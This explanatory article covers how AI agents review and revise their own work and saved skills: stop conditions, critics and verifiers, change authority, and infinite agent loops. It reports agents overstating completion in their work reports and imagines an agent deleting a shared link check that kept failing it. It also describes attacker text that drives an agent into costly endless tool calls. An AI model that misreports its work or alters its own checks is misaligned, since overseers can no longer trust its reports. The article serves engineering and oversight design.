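# Stop rules and change authority in AI agents that review and revise their own work

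## How agents review and revise their own work

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools and using the results to choose its next step. Many agents also review their own work by criticising a draft, revising it, and repeating the process. Some also rewrite things they will use again, such as saved procedures, instructions, tools and tests. Both practices can improve results, but an agent may also revise without end, let a saved procedure get worse, or change something without permission. Engineers contain these failures with rules for stopping, tests that a change must pass before the agent keeps it, limits on what the agent may alter, and ways to undo a change.

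### The agent and its harness

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the steps, supplies the tools and enforces limits. When the model outputs a request to read a file, the harness reads the file and puts its contents in the model's next input. The harness can also refuse a request, such as one to delete the file. Developers can write a limit into the model's instructions, but it works only to the extent that the model follows them. A limit built into the harness applies regardless of what the model outputs.

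The word "loop" causes some confusion because every agent already runs in one. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) separates this inner cycle (think, call a tool, read the result, choose again) from the loop that a person designs on top of it. The designed loop has a trigger, a goal, a way to verify the result, a stopping rule and memory that persists between runs. The harness provides the inner cycle, but somebody has to write down what counts as finished in a designed loop.

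### One cycle of draft, criticism and revision

One hypothetical example is an agent that does the ordinary job of writing a software project's weekly release notes from a list of code changes. Playbooks' *cron*, a community page for scheduling OpenAI's coding agent Codex, includes a prompt for drafting release notes every Friday from merged changes. *Using skills to accelerate OSS maintenance* (Sera, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses Codex for release preparation and other recurring work in two of its own code repositories.

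The agent has a "release notes" skill. A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file with optional scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write it as a triple S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R the supporting resources and C the conditions under which the skill applies. Here M tells the agent to group changes by area and give each one a line and a link, R holds a template and a script that fetches the merged changes, and C is a short description along the lines of "use when asked to write release notes". One Friday's run then goes like this:

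1. The harness starts the run. The model matches the task to the skill's description, loads the skill and calls the script, which returns forty changes.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. A critic receives the draft, the list of changes and the skill. A critic is a model, possibly the same one, that judges a draft and says what to change. It returns two objections: one change appears twice, and the entry about a removed configuration option doesn't tell users what to do instead.
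4. The model revises the draft to meet the objections.
5. The harness applies the stop condition, a rule that ends a loop and records the reason for ending. If the critic has no objections left, the loop ends in success. If three rounds have passed, it ends anyway. Otherwise the new draft goes back to step 3.

The three-round limit is a bound, which is a fixed limit on steps, time or money that ends a loop regardless of what the model outputs. Recording why a loop stopped matters because one that ran out of rounds looks, from outside, much like one that finished. Macedo lists success as a separate end state from "blocked", "stalled" and "exhausted", and insists that an error or a spent budget never counts as success.

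A critic's verdict is an opinion, and a model's opinion of its own work is often unreliable. A verifier is a check whose result does not depend on the author's opinion, such as a test suite or a measurement. For the release notes, a short script could confirm that all forty changes appear and that every link works. It could not check whether each entry explains its change correctly, so the agent also needs the critic or a human editor.

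### Two loops with different consequences

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces this cycle to two 2023 systems, Self-Refine and Reflexion. In Self-Refine, a model generates a text, criticises it and revises it in place. In Reflexion, the model also turns a failed attempt into a written lesson and uses it in later attempts. Whether an agent carries lessons into later attempts is the most important distinction in this subject.

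An output loop is repeated criticism and revision of one piece of work within a task. If the release-notes agent misreads a change and the critic misses it, one week's notes contain an error. Someone corrects the page, and next Friday's run starts from the same skill as before. Chen and colleagues write that refined outputs "evaporate" when the episode ends, and mistakes in the agent's working text go with them. (A published error can of course do harm outside the agent.)

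In an asset loop, the agent repeatedly revises things it keeps for later tasks. After the run above, it might add an instruction to its skill to name the replacement for every removed option. The benefit is that next Friday's first draft would get this right without help from the critic. But a mistaken instruction would also carry over to next Friday's draft.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give the asset loop a compact form. Let Π_j stand for the whole agent system when it takes up task j: its model, its context, its tools and the way these connect. The agent works on the task, leaving a record τ_j of what it observed and did, and receives feedback r_j. An update rule f then produces the agent that meets the next task:

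Π_{j+1} = f(Π_j, τ_j, r_j)

The designer wants f to maximize the total of U(Π_j, T_j) over all tasks, where U scores the agent's performance on task T_j. A pure output loop revises only the draft and leaves Π unchanged.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sketches one such f in code. The agent searches its library for a skill that fits the task and uses it if the confidence is above 0.8. Otherwise, the model drafts a new skill and the harness tests it in a sealed environment. If the skill passes, it goes into the library permanently. If it fails, the task goes to a person. The sketch includes no later check of the skill, so any flaw the tests don't cover stays in the library.

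### What an agent can keep, in order of reach

A reusable asset is anything the agent can change that shapes later tasks. Gao, Geng and their co-authors sort the changeable parts of an agent into model, context, tools and architecture. For the purpose of control it helps to split these further and rank them by how much later work one edit touches:

1. A note in memory ("the payments team wants its changes listed first") affects the tasks for which the agent retrieves that note.
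2. A skill affects every task that resembles its description.
3. A tool affects every skill that calls it. The script that fetches merged changes might also feed a security report.
4. An instruction file, which the harness loads whenever the agent works in a project, affects all work there.
5. A test, or the critic's own instructions, affects what passes for good work, and through that every later revision.
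6. Harness settings affect what the agent can do in any run, and they include the limits meant to contain it.
7. Model weights affect every task of every agent that runs on that copy of the model.

The order is rough, because a popular skill can reach further than a private instruction file. Developers share skills by copying folders from one repository to another. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) found 3,797,117 skill files in 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. Of those files, 50.5 percent were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection.

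### Who checks the change

In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort methods of self-improvement along two axes, one of which is what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment, its model through training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. Skills, memory and most harness changes belong to the deployment category. An agent's edits to its own tests belong to the evaluator category, which they treat as the foundation of the other three.

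The other axis is the level of human involvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit results and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review. The level can differ between loops in the same agent. If an editor reads every set of release notes before publication but nobody reads the edits to the skill, the output loop has a human in it and the asset loop is closed. A team that calls this agent "human-reviewed" may mean only that someone reviews the notes.

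Current products vary along this axis. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has an experimental feature that drafts skills and memory updates from past sessions. According to Google's *Auto Memory* page, the drafts wait in an inbox until the user approves or discards them. OpenAI's *Automations* page offers a sample prompt for a scheduled Codex run that reads the past day's sessions, updates skills that caused trouble and saves new ones for work the user often struggles with. The prompt ends by asking the agent to report any skills it made, so the user learns of new skills after they are created. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* has the loop built in, with the agent writing skills from experience and improving them during use.

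It is unknown how many skills agents have written, and Destefanis and colleagues list the number that agents create or maintain as an open question for users of their dataset. Evidence on the quality of these skills is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a result on SkillsBench, a benchmark for skills, in which human-written skills raised pass rates by 16.2 points and model-written ones brought no measurable gain. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that agents improved when using skills they had written themselves, with Codex rising from 71.5 to 75.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Code from 71.3 to 75.5. Those scores cover only the tasks for which each agent's own skills were available, 47 for Codex and 44 for Claude Code, so each gain amounts to about two tasks.

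### Three failures and the controls that answer them

The release-notes agent could loop forever if its critic asks for shorter entries in one round and fuller ones in the next, and no rule ends the exchange. Stop conditions prevent this, and the crudest and most dependable is a fixed limit on the loop. Macedo read fifty loops in a public catalogue and found that 74 percent named their end states, so stop conditions are familiar at least to people who publish their loops.

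When an agent uses a stored skill to write weekly notes from change lists, that skill could drift if each run adds a small rule to satisfy that week's critic, until the rules together make the agent leave out important changes. Drift is a gradual change in what a stored asset makes the agent do, which nobody decided on. The control for drift is an evidence gate, a test that a proposed edit must pass before it is kept. For example, the agent might have to show that the edited skill still produces acceptable notes for the change lists of ten past weeks.

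The agent could also alter something it was not asked to alter, for instance by deleting a shared link check because a broken link keeps failing it. Possible remedies can limit the agent's write scope or its change authority. Write scope is the set of files, settings and systems that an agent is technically able to alter. Change authority is the explicit right to make a given change take effect. OpenAI's sample prompt states the agent's authority as "Personal skills only, no repo skills." A separate setting determines the write scope. In Codex's read-only mode, tool calls that would modify files fail. In workspace-write mode, the agent can modify files only inside its working folder. With full access, it can change files anywhere without asking, so the prompt's instruction may be the only protection for the repository's skills. The further distinction between the right to propose a change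 and the right to commit it is part of the question of who may change what.

Some bad changes will get past all of these controls, so there must also be a way to reverse them. Reversal requires an earlier version to return to and a record of the asset's lineage, which covers where it came from, how it was revised and what happened when it was used. Without lineage, a maintainer who finds a harmful line in the skill can delete it but can't tell which weeks' notes it spoiled. Hermes Agent has a background process that tidies up skills. Nous Research restricts it to reviewing skills the agent itself wrote, and the most it can do to one is move it to an archive from which the user can recover it.

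### Why stopping on time does not protect what the agent saves

Suppose in the seventh week the critic objects that the notes are too long. The agent drops six entries about configuration, all trivial that week, and the critic accepts the notes. The loop ends in its second round, within its limit of three, and the harness correctly records success. Before the run closes, the agent adds a line to its skill with the apparent lesson that it should leave out configuration changes.

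Two weeks later, a developer removes an option that many users depend on. Following the skill, the agent leaves the removal out of its draft. The critic checks the draft against the same skill, so it finds nothing missing. The loop ends after one round, which counts as an improvement by the only measure the stop condition provides.

A tighter bound would not have helped, because it limits how often the agent revises the notes, and the harm came from one write to the skill. In the notation above, the stop condition depends on r_j, the feedback on the current task, while the value of a saved rule depends on U for future tasks. Something has to check the write itself, such as an evidence gate whose test cases include a removed option, or a person who reads the new line before it takes effect.

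The skill file is unlikely to supply that check. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and found steps for verifying results in only 35.2 percent of them. A model labelled the skills, with about 88 percent accuracy against human labels, and the sample left out skills with three or fewer recorded edits, so it leans towards skills that somebody maintains. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, looked at skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects and found that 53 percent never changed after adoption. They also point out that a person reading an outdated manual can notice the problem and work around it, whereas an agent carries out the outdated instructions in a skill.

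## How far an agent's judgement of its own work can be trusted

A stop condition based on success and an evidence gate on a saved skill both need something to judge whether the work is good. In the release-notes example, a critic makes that judgement, and the critic may be the same model that wrote the draft.

### The case against letting the author decide alone

The argument has three premises:

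1. An author and a critic that are the same model, or similar models, tend to make the same mistakes, so the critic misses what the author got wrong.
2. Models tend to rate their own text more highly than other judges do.
3. Training may reward a model for appearing to have finished, which makes it more likely to declare success.

If these hold, the author's approval is weak evidence of quality, and a second source should contribute to the judgement.

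There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement between accurate models and between models from one developer. On one leaderboard the rate of agreement was about 60 percent, as Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Adding judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), those ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, which matches their estimate. A second opinion can still help, though. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among three strong models helped to pick correct answers from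 another model's attempts.

A model's preference for its own text is harder to measure, because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with the other judges' rankings of the same answers. All eight judges, including some whose answers were among the weakest, placed their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The preference can extend to answers from the same model family, which most judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured more than humans and unrelated judges did. But it varies a lot between models. *UDA* (2025) reports a range from −38 to +90 percent on one set of questions, so some judges under-rate their own work.

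The behaviour in the third premise is well documented, but its cause is uncertain. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents commonly oversell incomplete work. One possible explanation it offers is that training rewards the appearance of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), models built and optimised other agents, and the researchers compared each final report with the record of the run. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a harness should check an agent's claim that it has finished and can accept an admission that it has not.

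### What the first experiments found

Early results with self-criticism looked promising. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 revise their own work on seven tasks for up to four rounds, and scores rose by about 20 points on average. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies beat its first attempts by 74.6 percent to 25.4 percent. Its score for writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts rose from 15 to 45.

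Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4's score rising only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent and ChatGPT's from 74.8 to 75.0. The weak point was the critic, since ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. A false step in a calculation is harder to spot than a missing word in a sentence because it can look just like a correct step. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above five percentage points.

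Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, investigated why earlier studies had found that models did better on reasoning tasks after reviewing their own answers. In their experiment, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. The first version followed the earlier studies and stopped the process as soon as the answer matched an answer key. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the second version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9 to 74.7 percent. GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent on a sample of 200 problems. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round.

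So the earlier improvement had depended on a stop rule that used the right answers to keep the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Without that rule, GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points on GSM8K after one round of review, depending on which of three wordings of the review prompt it received. Huang and colleagues also compared debate with majority voting, using nine responses for each. Three copies of a model that debated their answers scored 83.0 percent, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2 percent.

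In *CRITIC* (2023), Gou, Shao and colleagues gave the critic a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for maths problems. On three sets of 500 factual questions, ChatGPT's average score for overlap with the reference answers rose by 7.7 points with search and by 2.3 with the same prompts but no search engine. The tool made less difference in maths, where ChatGPT went from 72.5 to 78.2 percent on GSM8K with the interpreter and to 77.0 without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, got worse on another set of maths problems with or without the interpreter, so outside feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system in their 2026 survey bases its criticism on some external signal.

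### The blind spot and what reasoning models changed

A model may leave an error in place because it doesn't know better, or because it fails to apply what it knows to its own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by putting the same error in two places. In one condition the model's own reply already contained the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model could continue from there. In the other, the user's message contained the claim. Tsui defined the blind spot as

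B = 1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's reply) / P(correct answer | error in the user's message)

B is 0 if the model corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 1 if it corrects only the user's. It averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models not specially trained to reason, and was 41.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average by 89.3 percent, which indicates that the models were often able to correct the error but did not.

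Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, showed little or no blind spot. One of them, which DeepSeek trained from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, recovered from 91.6 percent of errors in its own reply and 88.9 percent of those in the user's message. On the same problems, B was 69 percent for the ordinary Llama model that Tsui used as the comparison. The likely reason is that ordinary instruction data contains almost no examples of someone noticing a mistake and backing up, while reasoning data contains many.

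This is the clearest change since 2023, but the main figure comes from planted errors. When Tsui showed models their own naturally occurring errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. That is a lower bound on how often they overlook something they know. Recovering from an error mid-answer also differs from deciding whether finished work is good enough to ship.

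### Four sources of judgement

Review takes the fewest resources when the same model does it in the same context. The harness prompts the agent to review what it has just done, and the agent can check the draft against everything the user said earlier. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rate their own code patches and tool actions this way. It compared each model's ratings with those it gave when the identical action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

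In the coding test, when the model rated patches in a new conversation, it ranked a patch that passed its tests above one that failed in about 99 of 100 pairs. This fell to 92 when it rated the patch as a follow-up, and to 89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for failing patches. In one setting the model was five times as likely to approve a patch written under the influence of a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads). Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and a larger reasoning budget gave no consistent improvement. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias often shrank or disappeared when a model judged another model's work, so a team that tests its critic on a fixed set of other models' patches could miss the problem.

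Using the same model in a fresh context removes this effect for the price of an extra session. It can't remove gaps in the model's knowledge, and the critic won't know what the user asked for unless the harness passes that on. The size of the benefit is also in dispute. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model review them. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its objections that match one. A fresh session scored 28.6 percent, a single review in the original session 27.1, and a second review in the original session 21.7. Only the gap to the second review was statistically reliable. (The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over the single review too, which Song withdrew after finding one run whose records could not be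 verified.)

These results may be compatible. Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings, while Song asked for a list of faults, and a list leaves less room for a generous overall verdict than a rating does. Thirty pieces of work is also a small sample for detecting a modest difference.

A different model has different knowledge and sometimes catches errors that the author's model cannot. In Song's second paper, on the same material, one fresh review by Opus plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, against 42.7 percent for two Opus reviews. However, the mixed pair did not clearly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A lightweight outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than self-review. Outside models also raised a new kind of false alarm, reporting that real features and tools did not exist because their knowledge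 did not include them. Both of Song's papers are preprints by one person, and nobody audited the matching program by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a larger comparison, tested 21 models as checkers and also found a benefit from using a different model. For strong reasoning models, the gain was largest when author and checker came from different families and minimal when a model checked itself.

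Every model reviewer had trouble noticing what was missing. GPT-5.4 caught 58 percent of the factual errors Song planted but only 21 percent of the missing functions. A critic of the release notes might therefore fail to notice that one change out of forty was left out, which a short script would catch every time.

The remaining source is a verifier such as that script, which checks only what somebody built it to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects false claims in coding agents' reports, 69.3 percent of which overstated success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed its changes to a new branch in the wrong repository. In another, a task required the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, but for some tables the code exited before creating them.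 A verifier also loses its independence if the agent can edit it.

### Approving everything and approving nothing

Critics can fail by approving too much or by rejecting too much. In 2023, ChatGPT approved nearly everything when used as a maths critic, and a later model showed the same bias. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on solutions to very difficult maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly labelled the steps "Correct". In an output loop, such a critic ends nearly every run after one round, so the agent would look excellent on a dashboard that counts rounds and successes.

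Other critics err in the opposite direction and always find another objection. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that one of its prompts made models reject correct proofs, which lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 percent. In an early-stopping study, covered under the rules for deciding when to stop, one critic never ended a loop. With such a critic, every loop runs to its limit, and the agent keeps revising drafts that were already good.

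Most critics fall somewhere in between, and simple arithmetic shows how much their approval is worth. Suppose 70 percent of an agent's drafts are good, and the critic catches 60 percent of the bad ones while wrongly rejecting 20 percent of the good ones. Out of 100 drafts:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Approved | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Rejected | 14 | 18 | 32 |

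Of the 68 drafts the critic approved, 12 (17.6 percent) are bad, down from 30 percent of drafts before review. Of the 32 it rejected, 14 (44 percent) needed no revision.

Before review, the odds that a draft is bad are 30 to 70. The critic passes 40 percent of bad drafts and 80 percent of good ones, so its approval multiplies those odds by 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. The odds become 15 to 70, which again means that 17.6 percent of approved drafts are bad. For a given mix of drafts, this percentage depends only on the ratio of the two passing rates. A much stricter critic that catches 95 percent of bad drafts but rejects 90 percent of good ones has the same ratio, 0.05 / 0.10, so its approvals are just as unreliable, even though it approves only 8.5 of every 100 drafts.

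The value of an approval also depends on how hard the task is. If only 30 percent of drafts are good, the first critic approves 28 bad drafts and 24 good ones, so most of its approvals are wrong even though the critic has not changed. A team that measured its critic on easy tasks would not expect this.

Running the loop for longer doesn't help unless the revisions improve on the first drafts. Suppose each of the 32 rejected drafts, after revision, has the same 70 percent chance of being good. After three rounds the critic has approved about 97 of the 100 pieces of work, and the harness records all of these as successes, though about 17 are bad.

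Requiring approval from a second critic with the same error rates would reduce the share of bad drafts among those approved to 9.7 percent (4.8 bad drafts and 44.8 good ones) if its mistakes were independent of the first critic's. If it always gave the same verdict as the first, the share would stay at 17.6 percent. Real pairs of models fall between these two cases, so the benefit of a second critic depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

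### Whether stronger models review themselves well enough

Part of this problem has faded as models have improved. The collapse that Huang and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to how current reasoning models behave, and Tsui's results suggest that such models will fix many slips before anyone sees the answer. In a fresh context, the models in Khullar's coding test were very good at telling working patches from broken ones. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which unaided self-correction still helps somewhat when the model revisits explicit, checkable constraints. This fits the large gains that Self-Refine reports on writing sentences from word lists.

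The evidence therefore supports self-review for short problems with a definite answer, requirements the model can check against the text, and small code changes reviewed in a fresh context. Even in these cases, an automated check is better where one exists.

The reply is weaker for harder work, because an error that a strong model leaves in its work tends to be one it can't detect. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that strong solvers were more likely to pass a wrong solution if they or a related model had written it. It suggests that such models may already check themselves while solving, so a further check adds little. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two best checkers overall but did worst on errors in its own solutions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), moving to each vendor's more capable model did not remove the shared errors either. The models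 in Khullar's test date from 2024 and 2025, so the bias it measured may have shrunk since, but none of these studies shows that it has.

The evidence for trusting an agent's judgement of its own work is weakest when the agent must say whether a long job is complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that agents that covered more of their task still overclaimed. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. A harness can check that claim without a critic by running the delivered file before accepting the report.

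## Loops that never end

An agent can fail to stop because nothing in its code guarantees an end. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this failure an infinite agentic loop, which they define as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound.

A feedback path is any route by which the result of an action leads back to the same action. It can be a loop in the code, a retry after an error, two agents that keep handing work to each other, or a workflow whose last step leads to its first. Costly actions include calls to a paid model or tool. State-growing actions add to something the next round has to read, usually the message history. A bound is effective only if it applies to the specific feedback path.

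A loop is called infinite if its code allows it to run forever, even if a particular run ends. An agent with this defect may finish properly a thousand times before it receives an input that keeps it looping.

### Long runs and useless runs

A step limit stops an agent that is stuck in an infinite loop, but it can also stop one that only needs more steps to finish. An agent that moves a large program to a new library may need 500 steps, which a limit of 1,000 would allow. LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of connected steps, ends a run with an error when it reaches a maximum number of steps. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, this error often comes from an infinite loop, but complex graphs may also reach the default limit naturally. The developer can raise the limit for a large graph, and LangChain's example raises it to 1,000, but if the graph contains an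 endless cycle, a higher limit only lets the agent repeat the cycle more times before the run ends.

Even a loop with a limit can achieve nothing, as when the release-notes critic keeps reversing its own advice until the three rounds run out. Catching this earlier requires a way to detect a lack of progress, which belongs with the rules for when to stop revising.

### Why an exit is not a bound

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the basic loop in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The software calls the model and checks the output. If the output contains tool calls, the software runs them, adds the results to the input and calls the model again. If it contains text of the required type and no tool calls, the loop ends. A run that exceeds the `max_turns` setting ends with an error.

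The rule about tool calls is an exit, because it ends the loop when the model's output takes a certain form. The turn limit is a bound. The code of a graph library on docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, has both. The loop continues while any steps are waiting to run, and before each round the code compares a step counter with a limit. An agent's output may affect which steps are waiting, but not the counter.

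A developer who relies on the exit alone is predicting that the model will eventually produce the right kind of output. Hou and colleagues found such a prediction in bisheng, an open-source project whose code for calling models from the company Moonshot runs as follows:

1. The code calls the model and reads the reason it gives for finishing.
2. If the reason is "tool_calls" and the tool is web search, the code adds the model's request and a reply to the message history.
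3. The code calls the model again with the longer history, and repeats this until the model gives some other reason for finishing.

The loop has no limit on calls or time. The code's `break` statement ends only an inner loop over the tools the model has requested. If the model requests a tool other than web search, the code leaves the inner loop, finds that the finishing reason is still "tool_calls", and calls the model again.

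If the model decides when to stop, other people can influence that decision. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can't change the agent's code but can send it a prompt, a document or a support ticket. If the text leads the model to keep requesting tools, a single message can occupy the service and run up its bill.

### A planner and an assistant that keep trying

LiteRAG, another project in the study, has a planner that asks a model for a plan in a fixed format and then parses the answer. If parsing fails, the code catches the error and asks again. If the plan parses but fails a later check, the code resets its success flag to false, which also makes it ask again. The planner has no limit on retries, time or tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for).

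Retrying is sensible in most cases. If each attempt at a request independently has probability p of producing a usable plan, the planner needs 1/p calls on average, or two calls if p is one half. The probability that a limit of n attempts cuts off such a request before it succeeds is (1 − p)^n, which is only about 1 in 1,000 for p = 0.5 and n = 10. But some requests may have p = 0, for instance because the model always puts a remark in front of the data the parser expects, and without a limit the planner would retry these forever.

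The other example comes from a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for developers. Its code calls the model inside a `while True` loop that ends only when the response contains a tool call or usable text. If the response is empty or malformed, the code adds a user message, "Respond with a real output.", and calls the model again. This is a small output loop, with a check, a criticism and another attempt. The criticism is the same every time, so if it doesn't help the model at first, later rounds give the model little new information to work with.

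Each failed attempt also makes the next one slightly more expensive, because the model has to read all the earlier corrections. One short sentence adds little, but a loop that adds search requests or error messages grows faster. If the input starts at a tokens and grows by d tokens per round, the model reads this many tokens over n rounds:

n·a + d·n(n − 1)/2

If the first call's input is 2,000 tokens and the input grows by 1,000 tokens with each call, 100 calls take in 5.15 million tokens in total, compared with 200,000 if the input stayed the same length. Eventually the history no longer fits in the model's input and the call fails. That may end the loop by accident, unless the code responds to the failure by retrying.

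### Which loop a limit covers

Many of these frameworks offer limits, but an agent can contain a limit and still loop forever. To prevent this, the limit must cover the feedback path, meaning that every trip round the path counts towards the limit and nothing resets the count. Hou and colleagues call this bound coverage. In their example, a limit on an inner agent's turns does not stop an outer evaluator from repeatedly calling that agent.

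Suppose a developer builds the release-notes agent with OpenAI's SDK. The code runs a writer agent with a limit of ten turns, gives the draft to a critic, and runs the writer again with the critic's objections. The turn limit applies to each call of the run function, so every revision starts a new count. The critic can therefore send the draft back any number of times without the writer ever exceeding its limit.

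OpenAI's documentation includes a `while True` loop that waits for a person to type a message, runs the agent and prints the reply. It is safe because each pass needs a new message from the person, not because of the turn limit. If a developer copied this code and replaced the person with a critic, the loop could repeat forever.

A limit on the outer loop can also fail to stop an inner loop. The Rust library on docs.rs checks its counter between steps. If a step contains a planner like LiteRAG's, the planner can call the model forever, and the library will never reach its next check.

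This also limits the protection that default settings offer. Tessl, a site with copies of software documentation, lists a default of ten turns for version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's SDK, which dates from November 2025. LangGraph has a default step limit, and CrewAI has an iteration cap. LangChain warns that disabling the maximum iterations setting in its older agent executor may cause infinite loops. Developers can set termination conditions in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents. A default protects a developer who never thought about limits, but only in the loop that the framework runs. It doesn't cover a loop that the developer writes around the framework or inside one of its steps.

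### How nested limits multiply

Suppose the release-notes harness allows 10 revisions, each revision may take 20 steps, and each step may call the model 3 times if the call fails. The worst case is

10 × 20 × 3 = 600 calls

before counting the critic's own calls. If "3 retries" means three further attempts after the original one, the total is 800. A supervising agent that could run the whole job up to five times would raise 600 to 3,000. Each of these limits looks modest to the person who sets it, and different people may set them in different parts of the code.

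If the steps have no limit, the worst case becomes 10 × s × 3, where s can be any number. The limits on revisions and retries still apply, but they no longer cap the total. Lowering them from 10 and 3 to 2 and 1 would not help, because a single revision could run forever.

The remedy is one budget for the whole job. If the harness allows 200 model calls in total and counts every layer's calls against that number, the worst case is 200 calls however many layers there are. Similarly, Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks include default budgets that follow the feedback path across tools, handoffs and graph steps, and warn about any cycle that no limit covers. They advise developers to put limits and timeouts on every retry and to cap the size of the message history. According to the documentation of Narrative, a data platform, a limit on calls is also a rough limit on spending, since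 each round uses one model call. It is only rough because a call with a longer history costs more.

A shared budget can run out in the middle of useful work, so the harness needs to record that the job is unfinished. That information is easy to lose when an agent's error is converted into normal output. For example, OpenAI's SDK lets a developer replace the turn-limit error with an ordinary final output, and the documentation's example begins "I couldn't finish within the turn limit." A program that only checks whether the agent returned text would treat that message as a finished result.

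### Searching published code for infinite loops

Hou and colleagues built a program called IAL-Scan to find these defects before anyone runs the agent. It works in five stages:

1. It reads a project's Python code and lists the parts that matter: conditions that keep a loop going, calls to models and tools, additions to stored state, exits and limits. It translates the features of eight frameworks into the same terms, so it can recognise a cycle between LangGraph steps even though the code contains no `while`.
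2. It connects these parts in a graph and looks for groups in which every part can lead to every other, since the agent can repeat such a group. It ignores exits at this stage because they affect whether a cycle stops and not whether it exists.
3. It discards cycles that the agent can't reach, cycles that do nothing costly, and familiar harmless ones such as code that reads a list page by page.
4. It works out what decides whether each remaining cycle continues, which might be a counter, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. Then it checks for a limit that covers the cycle. A framework's default limit counts if it applies to that path, but a disabled limit or a limit on some other loop does not.
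5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the relevant code and can remove doubtful cases from the list but not add any.

The researchers ran the scanner on 6,549 public GitHub repositories, each with at least one star and containing an application, not a tutorial. Code analysis found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed every report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 percent. The six false alarms were real feedback paths with a limit the scanner missed, such as a counter outside the loop body.

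| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycle without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 4 |

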